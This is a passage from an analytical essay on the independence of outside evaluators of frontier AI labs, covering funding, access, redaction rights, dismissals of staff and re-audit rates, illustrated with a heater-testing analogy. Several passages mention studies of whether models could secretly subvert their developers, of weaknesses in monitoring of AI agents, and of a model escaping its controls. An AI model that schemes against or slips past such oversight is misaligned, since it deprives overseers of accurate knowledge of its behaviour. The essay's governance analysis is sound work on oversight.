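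The Gujarat experiment is only indirect evidence on this. Earlier work by Bazerman and his colleagues suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, and Duflo and colleagues saw their experiment as a test of whether new incentives could overcome this bias. The incentives did change what auditors reported. But a second laboratory can check a pollution reading within days, so a reading leaves far less room for self-deception than an opinion on whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Auditors giving such opinions may not respond to penalties for lying, so the principal needs to prevent them from becoming attached to the client's interests in the first place.

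Such reforms are hard to pass. In 2002 three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported a rule that would have made companies change auditors periodically, but Congress left it out of the law it passed that year. Moore and his co-authors argue that the public demands action after a scandal and then loses interest, while the audit profession, which has much more at stake, keeps lobbying.

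### What disclosure does to advice

The usual alternative to removing a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with students who guessed the value of the coins in a jar and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jar briefly from a distance, and each received a suggested value from an adviser who could examine it closely.

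Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about this incentive and about $24 if the guesser did.

The guessers discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know. Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate, as the heater firm did when the agency subtracted 0.1 from its reports. Advisers may also feel freer to exaggerate once the listener has been warned.

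A professional firm might behave better than the advisers, who were strangers with no reputation to protect. But if a testing firm discloses that a tenth of its income comes from the manufacturer, the agency, like the guessers, still doesn't know how much to discount the firm's report. Disclosure is more useful when the agency can respond by choosing a different firm, or when embarrassment leads the firm to end the conflict of interest.

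### How AI evaluators earn their living

Most AI evaluators depend on developers to select them, give them access or pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" (reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

METR is unusually strict about who funds it. Its money comes mainly from foundation and individual donations, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. In *Featured Research*, it also lists its joint work with developers as uncompensated.

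METR does use "significant free tokens", which means that developers let it run their models without charge. (Tokens are the short pieces of text by which companies meter the use of a language model.) This saves METR money, but access to unreleased models is probably more important. METR can look for another donor if one leaves, but only Anthropic can let it test an unreleased Claude model. That dependence helps explain METR's disclosed incentive to stay on good terms with developers.

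SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. METR has disclosed strong social ties between its staff and AI company employees, which Gyges thinks would probably disqualify it under the rules for accountants. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

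None of this shows that METR has softened a conclusion to please a friend. But moral seduction doesn't require money, so refusing payment leaves part of the problem in place. Gyges, who praised METR's candour, could make the case partly because METR had disclosed the ties. The disclosure gave a critic something to examine, as it should, but neither METR nor its critics can say how much readers should discount METR's reports.

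Accenture, a consulting firm, has commercial ties to Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Nine months later, Anthropic chose Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

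If an Accenture evaluator finds a serious fault in Claude, the finding could hurt a product that colleagues elsewhere in the firm are selling to clients. This conflict of interest could influence what the evaluators look for, even if Anthropic makes no threats and neither company intends it. The danger is greater if the people who manage the evaluation also share in the profits from the product's sales.

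Anthropic has partly agreed with the concern about payment. It said it would fund Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency" of the work, but that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. In its blog post on the deal, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic also said that Accenture would draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI when evaluating the models. The arrangement is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that there are no standards yet for such work.

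Urgency is a fair reason to start before a better fund exists, but it doesn't explain choosing a business partner, since Anthropic could have paid a firm that sells nothing built on Claude. In October 2026, Anthropic published criteria for evaluators, which included holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but the loss might end the careers of the people who run the Anthropic account.

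On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to The Straits Times, the letter set three minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them, and it should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

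Accenture appears to fail the second condition because its partnership, with 30,000 trainees, is significant. METR appears to meet all three. But these conditions would allow a developer to choose its evaluator, pay it a flat fee and decline to hire it again. That is close to the old system in Gujarat, where an auditor that expected a clean report to win next year's contract had a reason to write one even without a bonus. To close this gap, the conditions would also have to specify who selects the evaluator and who can dismiss it.

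Both companies have been accused of controlling their evaluators, and both have responded mainly by promising evaluators freedom over their work. Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it has previously worked with control their own methods, criteria and conclusions. OpenAI said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose conflicts of interest, and that the findings should be left to the assessors. These promises are useful, but an evaluator that wants another contract may still be cautious about using its freedom.

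A developer can also fire the staff its evaluators rely on for information. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account, saying the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Formosa Deportiva quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

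### Licensed verifiers

Several American proposals would have the state license evaluators and leave developers to hire them. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the usual design, in which the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private *independent verification organisations* that compete to certify developers. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules become outdated, whereas private verifiers are closer to the technology and can keep their standards current.

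Connecticut has enacted a pilot programme that allows its consumer-protection department to approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates help a developer in court but don't fully protect it from liability. At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which LawAI reports failed in the 2026 session, would have let developers gain protection from tort liability by meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general.

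LawAI objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers under these frameworks. Evidence from Gujarat gives this objection some force. Auditors there already needed a certificate from the regulator and could lose it for false reports. They also had to rotate, which many proposals for auditing reform recommend. Despite these rules, 29% of their readings were false.

Legal protection could increase the pressure for leniency. Fathom, a nonprofit that backs the licensing model, wants certification to create a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer met a heightened standard of care, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. A court would then assume that a certified developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. A careless developer gains much more from this protection than from a report that reassures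 customers, so such a developer would pay more to find a lenient verifier.

Connecticut's limit of five verifiers may help, because in a small market each firm's reputation is more visible and more valuable. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentration can improve auditing, but say that even very concentrated markets in recent American history have not kept reporting reliable without oversight. The state could reduce the danger more directly by assigning a verifier to each developer, without changing the rest of the licensing scheme.

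### Pooled money and public bodies

A pooled fund keeps an evaluator's pay from depending on any one developer. For example, a law could charge each developer a levy in proportion to its spending on training models, so that a harsh report would neither raise nor lower the levy. But evaluators would still compete for developers' approval if developers could choose among them, so the fund also needs the power to assign evaluators.

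Whoever controls the fund can influence the evaluators. Representatives of the largest developers might sit on its board and quietly favour evaluators they are comfortable with. Donors can raise similar doubts, as complaints about METR's links to Anthropic's investors show. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a few entities control oversight.

A public body can select, pay and dismiss evaluators without asking the developer. In his September 2026 essay proposing embedded evaluators, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, who answers to the regulator, and this weakens the comparison. SE Gyges makes much the same complaint about Anthropic's use of METR.

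Public employment doesn't guarantee competence or independence either, as the FAA's oversight of Boeing showed. A government may also want a lenient report, for example to protect a national industry. Giving the body a fixed budget and its director a fixed term would make it harder for ministers to punish an unwelcome finding.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

LawAI prefers to make developers buy liability insurance. A developer would still choose its insurer and pay the premium, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, while a verifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and charges $10 million a year to cover it. If the true chance is 3%, the insurer will pay out $30 million a year on average and lose $20 million.

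This gives the insurer a reason to send competent inspectors and to believe them. The insurer may also have more reason than the developer to prevent accidents. LawAI compares this to fire insurance. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours. The owner has little reason to pay for that protection, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house that doesn't burn.

An insurer's incentive to reduce risk is weaker for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its insurer has $5 billion of capital. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can lose only its capital, so its expected loss is $50 million a year. It would spend no more than that to remove a risk whose expected harm is twenty times as large. An insurer also pays only for damage that a claimant can trace to the developer, and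 it could collect premiums for many years before a rare disaster showed that it had underestimated the risk.

Insurers may not want to insure AI. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box". A law requiring cover that nobody would sell would amount to a ban on frontier models. Some people would welcome a ban, but legislators should decide on one openly.

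*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes two ways to keep insurers in the market. A federal database of AI incidents would supply the missing figures on how often losses happen and how large they are. A federal backstop, modeled on the law that governs nuclear accidents, would cover catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb. The database would make inspections and prices more accurate. The backstop might persuade insurers to offer cover, but for losses above the point where the government began to pay, the public would again be relying on a party with no money at risk.

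The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Developer | Developer | Developer | Other business with the developer depends on goodwill |
| METR at Anthropic | Developer | Donors | Developer, by ending access | Fear of losing access; friendships |
| Licensed verifier | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer; the state can withdraw the licence | Verifiers compete to be lenient |
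| Pooled fund that assigns evaluators | Fund | All developers, through a levy | Fund | Developers gain control of the fund |
| Public body | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Government | Too little expertise; political pressure |
| Mandatory insurance | Developer picks the insurer, which picks the inspectors | Developer, through premiums | Developer can change insurer; insurer can refuse cover | The insurer's losses stop at its capital |

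### What the heater agency should arrange

The agency can combine several of these measures. It could charge manufacturers a levy based on their sales, pay testing firms a flat fee that covers the full cost of testing, and draw lots to decide which firm tests which manufacturer's heaters. Only the agency should be able to end an assignment. If a manufacturer complains about a tester, the agency can investigate, but it should keep the tester in place meanwhile so that manufacturers can't use complaints to remove strict testers.

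The researchers in Gujarat drew new auditors each year, which may be too often when a tester needs months to learn how a product works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Frontier AI is probably one of them, since an evaluator needs time to learn a developer's internal systems. Longer assignments also give friendships and habits more time to form. To limit this, the agency might keep a firm on a manufacturer's heaters for three years but replace a third of the firm's testers each year. The new testers would learn from the old ones but would have no past clearances of their own to defend.

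Drawing lots is harder when there are few firms. If only six firms can test a new kind of heater and four work for manufacturers, a ban on commercial ties leaves two. The agency could let a firm with ties to one manufacturer test only other manufacturers' heaters, though it should watch for a firm that is too harsh on its client's rivals. Anthropic's early talks with Hugging Face raise a similar question, because Hugging Face hosts models that compete with Claude. A tester known to be biased towards strictness is still useful to an agency that mostly fears leniency, if manufacturers can appeal to a second tester with no stake in the result.

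## Access, and the right to report what is found

Suppose the heater agency has collected its levy, drawn lots and assigned an aligned firm that gains nothing by being lenient. The firm still depends on the manufacturer, which supplies the heaters for testing, keeps the customer complaints, employs the engineers and may claim that parts of the firm's report are trade secrets. If the manufacturer controls what the firm sees and says, the public may learn no more than it would from a corrupt firm.

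### How an honest firm can mislead

Suppose one heater in ten has a faulty valve, and the firm tests ten heaters. If the firm picks them at random from the warehouse, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one fault. If the manufacturer picks ten that it has already checked and found sound, the firm has no chance of finding one, even though its report is truthful in both cases.

Control over publication is harder for outsiders to notice. Suppose 20 of the 100 heater models on sale are dangerous. Manufacturers have a testing firm check half of the models, whether or not they suspect a fault. The firm finds all ten dangerous models in that half, and the manufacturers block every unfavourable report. Buyers then see 40 favourable reports, all of them true. The other 60 models have no report, and 20 of those are dangerous. A buyer can't tell the ten models that failed a test from the 50 that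 nobody tested.

Suppose the firm can name the models whose reports a manufacturer has blocked, but can't describe what it found. Buyers can then identify ten dangerous models without reading the reports.

Manufacturers sometimes have good reasons to keep a report private. If they also block ten of the 40 favourable reports to protect trade secrets, only half of the 20 models with blocked reports are dangerous. That is still much higher than the one in five among untested models, so buyers should treat a blocked report as a warning. But a manufacturer with a dangerous model can say it was protecting a trade secret.

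### Terms to settle before work starts

The firm and the manufacturer need to agree on the scope of the work and who can change it. If the manufacturer asks only whether the valve opens at the legal pressure, the firm could answer correctly and still miss the real danger, such as the valve sticking after two winters. The firm should be free to follow a problem beyond the original question, and to say publicly if the manufacturer narrows that question halfway through.

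Access to documents helps little if the firm must ask for each one by name, because it can't request a failed test it doesn't know about. The firm should get an index of all tests and complaints and choose from that. It should also be able to interview staff without their managers present. Someone who had questioned Boeing's representatives in private might have learned how slowly a test pilot had reacted to MCAS.

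The contract should set a minimum period of access that the manufacturer can't shorten, since even a good team can do little in the four days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

A *redaction right* lets the assessed party remove information from a report before publication. The contract should list what the manufacturer may remove, such as drawings of an unreleased valve, and forbid removing a result merely because it is embarrassing. It should also set a deadline for redactions, because without one the manufacturer can delay the report until after people have bought their heaters for the winter.

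The firm should also have the right to say that the manufacturer redacted something, what kind of material it was, and whether the firm's conclusions depend on it. This gives readers the same kind of warning as the list of blocked reports did.

The firm also needs the right to leave publicly. If it has to leave quietly, the manufacturer can keep citing its name, and customers will think the firm is still checking the heaters. If it can leave and say why, it can threaten to do so when the manufacturer withholds records. But it can carry out the threat only once, and afterwards no tester is left inside, so it will probably tolerate a lot before leaving.

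METR asked developers for several of these terms on 14 October 2026. According to Reuters, it proposed private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its own terms the next day, creating three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge publicly. Those in the third have similar publication rights and roughly the access of an employee. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

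METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far. Anthropic has given six METR staff company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

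Accounts of the limits differ slightly. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. UA.News lists almost the same three categories as information that Anthropic is allowed to have removed from METR's reports. The difference matters because an evaluator that has seen the information can judge whether it affects a conclusion, even if it can't publish it, while one that hasn't seen it can only say there is a gap.

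Six people also can't read everything a large company writes, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that the bank supervisors to whom Anthropic compares its evaluators work in whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up, and says their findings should be treated as results from a pilot.

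If the evaluators read a random 5% of internal documents, they have a 64% chance of finding a problem that appears in 20 documents, but only a 5% chance of finding one that appears in a single document. An employee's hint about where to look could help more than reading twice as many documents, so Anthropic's encouragement to its staff may be one of the most useful terms in the arrangement.

A different weakness of the first tier is that an evaluator hoping for promotion has a reason not to annoy Anthropic while Anthropic can still block its report. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

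### METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is moving

On 5 November, METR published the results of a separate project, in which its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that this work began well before the embedded evaluations and is not part of them (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

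The question matters for safety because AI that greatly speeds up AI research could produce dangerous capabilities suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also gave them results for unreleased models.

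METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't surprise it.

The main measurement behind this is an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's models have gained points on its version of the index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers statistical error in the trend, but not the risk that the tests are a poor guide to what models can do in practice. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

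Reaching such conclusions takes judgement as well as access. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR's view of what might slow future progress also changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a team that left after two weeks might have published one of the earlier views.

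Readers can't follow most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and the assessment discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and list what it had seen but couldn't describe. Bot Mutiny summarises that list as intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

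Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

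These redactions don't show how the October arrangement will work, because it gives Anthropic a much narrower right to redact. Estimates of algorithmic progress don't obviously count as customer data, privileged information or model architecture, so METR might have been free to publish them under the October terms. Much will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets "model architecture".

Anthropic also narrowed the project's scope partway through. It had agreed to let METR check how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. This may have been an ordinary change of priorities, or it may have spared Anthropic an awkward finding, and outsiders can't tell which. They know about the check only because METR was free to mention it.

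Long stays inside a company can create personal conflicts of interest too. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also warned readers that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Anthropic's public and private reports

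In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a longer private version, which METR compared with the public one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

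Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions. In the public one, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

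The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. But it would have been just as true if the factor had been 1.2, and it gave readers no reason to think the company might already have passed 2.

The number matters because it is close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thought it probably already had. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that she had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted report, so she was in much the same position as any other reader.

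Confidentiality doesn't explain the August wording well, because writing "roughly two" would have revealed nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. An evaluator that can compare a public statement with its internal version, and report whether they give the same impression, can catch this kind of gap without publishing any secrets. The heater firm should ask for the same right over the manufacturer's safety brochures.

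METR's earlier reviews suggest that a redaction right doesn't prevent criticism. When METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised, among other things, a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In a pilot review the year before, METR found that the public version of Anthropic's report contained much of the evidence for its claims, so readers could judge more of it for themselves.

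### OpenAI's pilot and November agreements

OpenAI has given evaluators narrower tasks. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside the company testing how it monitors its own AI agents. They reported finding weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

OpenAI signed its agreements with the four embedded assessors on 16 November. The table compares their terms with those of the summer pilot and of METR's arrangement at Anthropic. Most details about OpenAI come from thezvi's quotations of announcements by the company and the assessors.

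| Evaluator | Question | Time and access | Limits and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (summer pilot) | How well does OpenAI monitor its own agents? | Three weeks inside the company | Published that they had found weaknesses |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
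| METR at OpenAI | Did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed; METR sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks; selected models, tests and results | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
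| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training? | Its own researchers and analysis software | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |
| METR at Anthropic (October) | What are Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices? | Six people with access similar to an employee's | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |

(Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for actions that succeed.)

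Apollo will examine four specific claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Because the question is narrow, a report that one of these claims is false would be hard to dismiss as opinion.

But OpenAI helped choose the questions, and none of the agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety practices. The assessors have no access to its internal chat system, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. thezvi considers the partners credible and the work valuable, but thinks the access is nothing like the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI says the terms balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the field has not yet agreed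 on standards for such assessments.

The limit on what Transluce can publish could keep a lot from the public. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9, compared with 1.7 in an estimate Anthropic had published, because METR included unreleased models. If METR had been under Transluce's restriction, the public would not have learned what those models added.

Apollo has agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is unusual but has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, and a formal attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true and damaging statement out of the report if no other evidence supports it. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to attest to something and how this limits its conclusions,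 similar to the heater firm that can name a blocked report but can't describe it.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

An interview is useful only if the employee feels able to answer. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October. Two of them say they were fired for their contact with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information.

thezvi reports that all three had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He also quotes one of them, Mikita Balesni, on his last week at the company. Balesni had watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why they needed to negotiate at all, given Altman's promise. By his account, nobody had a good answer. The three later criticised the November agreements too, arguing that such terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what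 it wants to hide.

Both accounts of the dismissals could be true. If a company's rules on sensitive information make no exception for evaluators, an employee may break those rules by speaking frankly to one. Outsiders haven't seen what the three shared, so they can't judge whether it went beyond what the evaluators needed.

A colleague's dismissal can discourage other employees from reporting problems, regardless of who is right. Suppose ten engineers at a heater manufacturer know about a sticking valve, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to a visiting tester. The tester then has a 97% chance of hearing about it from at least one of them. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each engineer's chance to 5%, the tester's chance falls to 40%.

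A manufacturer should still be able to dismiss someone who sells its designs. The contract should therefore list the topics staff may discuss with evaluators and the documents they may show them, and forbid punishing staff for sharing anything on the list. An unsure employee could then check the list instead of guessing how a manager would react.

### Evidence or trusted judgement

Developers and evaluators also disagree about how much the public should see. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She was giving her own views rather than METR's.

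Cotra thinks it is too early for outside evaluators to verify companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled ways to measure the risk. Much of the debate about evaluators assumes that verification will be their job, but she wants them to investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and looking for evidence. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator's honesty, but not its judgement on difficult questions.

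She expects published evidence to have several benefits. Companies could learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which they rarely do in private because sharing with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards. They have less to gain from speed than employees do, so they would probably balance speed and safety differently. Published evidence would also expose weak evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether it investigated well, and a developer can get away with hiring a friendly one.

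The last benefit matters most to a principal that can't judge the work itself. The heater agency can't interpret pressure readings, so if it receives only a verdict, it has to take the firm's word. If the readings are available too, a university engineer can check them and say so if they don't support the verdict.

Cotra accepts that full transparency isn't possible, because evaluators have limited time and developers have legitimate secrets. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the investigators published an account of their methods, but not the prompts or code they used.

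McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap applies more to some kinds of evidence than to others. Publishing how a developer detects a misbehaving model lets rivals copy a safeguard, while publishing which training methods have sped up its research lets them move faster too. METR's November assessment dealt mainly with the second kind of evidence, so it is a particularly hard case for transparency. That difficulty doesn't justify the same secrecy about incidents or safeguards, although a developer may need time to fix a weakness before anyone describes it.

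The developer's explanation is also hard to test. Keeping training methods secret protects Anthropic's business as well as the public, so a company that cared only about its business would have wanted the same redactions and could have given the same reason. Readers should therefore put little weight on the stated motive and ask whether a less revealing disclosure would have been enough, such as a rounded figure, a range or publication a year later.

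### The fear of leaks

Developers also fear that evaluators will pass on what they learn, accidentally or deliberately. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that disputes arise because information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

Some of this fear is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. It treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

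Neither incident involved an evaluator giving anything to a rival. The added risk from giving a few more people access is also easy to overstate. If a developer already trusts 600 employees with certain files, giving six evaluators access increases the number of people who could leak them by only 1%.

Unlike employees, evaluators may work for several developers. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even an evaluator that never shares a document could reveal something by asking one company about an idea it had seen succeed at another. Separate teams for each developer would reduce this risk, though they would be a burden for a small organisation. Keeping sensitive files on the developer's own computers also helps, and the hardware Anthropic supplies to METR may serve this purpose. However, the developer may then be able to see what the evaluators read, so the contract should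 specify who can look at the access records.

Penalties for leaking would reassure developers, but badly written ones could deter an evaluator from reporting a danger. The contract should treat passing a training method to a competitor differently from warning a regulator that a model has escaped its controls.

Someone also has to settle disputes over redactions. In the heater case, the agency can read the full report, decide whether a drawing is a trade secret, and act on the finding even if the public never sees the evidence. With Anthropic and OpenAI, the public is the principal, but it gets the redacted version and has nobody to settle disputes for it. Under the October arrangement, METR can object to a redaction publicly, but it can't restore what Anthropic has removed. A regulator with the right expertise could read the full report on the public's behalf and rule on disputed redactions.

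## Checking the delegate's work

Even a firm with full access and the right to publish may clear a heater it knows is dangerous. The agency can discourage this with *re-audits*, in which a second laboratory independently repeats a sample of the firm's tests.

### How many clearances to re-audit

A selfish firm compares what it would gain from a false clearance with what it can expect to lose. It loses something only if the agency selects that clearance for a re-audit and the re-audit then detects the falsehood. To deter the firm, the agency needs:

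*re-audit rate × chance that a re-audit detects a false clearance × loss if caught ≥ gain from a false clearance*

Suppose the firm gains 2 from a false clearance and loses 20 if caught, in any common unit, and a re-audit detects a false clearance half the time. The firm's expected loss is then 10 times the re-audit rate, so the agency must re-audit at least 20% of clearances for that loss to match the gain. The colleges in Gujarat re-audited the same share of readings.

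With the loss fixed at 20, the necessary rate varies as follows:

| Firm's gain from a false clearance | Re-audit detects 25% | Re-audit detects 50% | Re-audit detects 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | No rate is enough | 100% | 50% |

Thorough re-audits can cost less overall than superficial ones because the agency needs fewer of them. A laboratory that only rereads the firm's paperwork might detect 10% of false clearances, and the agency would then have to re-audit every clearance to deter a firm that stands to gain 2. The agency can also increase what the firm loses if caught, for example by requiring a bond that the firm would forfeit.

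A single re-audit rate for all heaters fails to deter the most valuable false clearances. Re-auditing one in five is enough if a manufacturer offers the firm 2, but the maker of a best-selling model might offer 5, which would require re-auditing one in two. The agency won't know what each manufacturer would pay, but it can use sales as a rough guide and re-audit popular models more often.

An aligned firm will sometimes incur the penalty for an honest mistake. If it wrongly clears 2% of heaters, it should expect to lose 0.04 per clearance at the one-in-five rate. The agency can add this amount to the fee it pays so that the penalty doesn't deter aligned firms.

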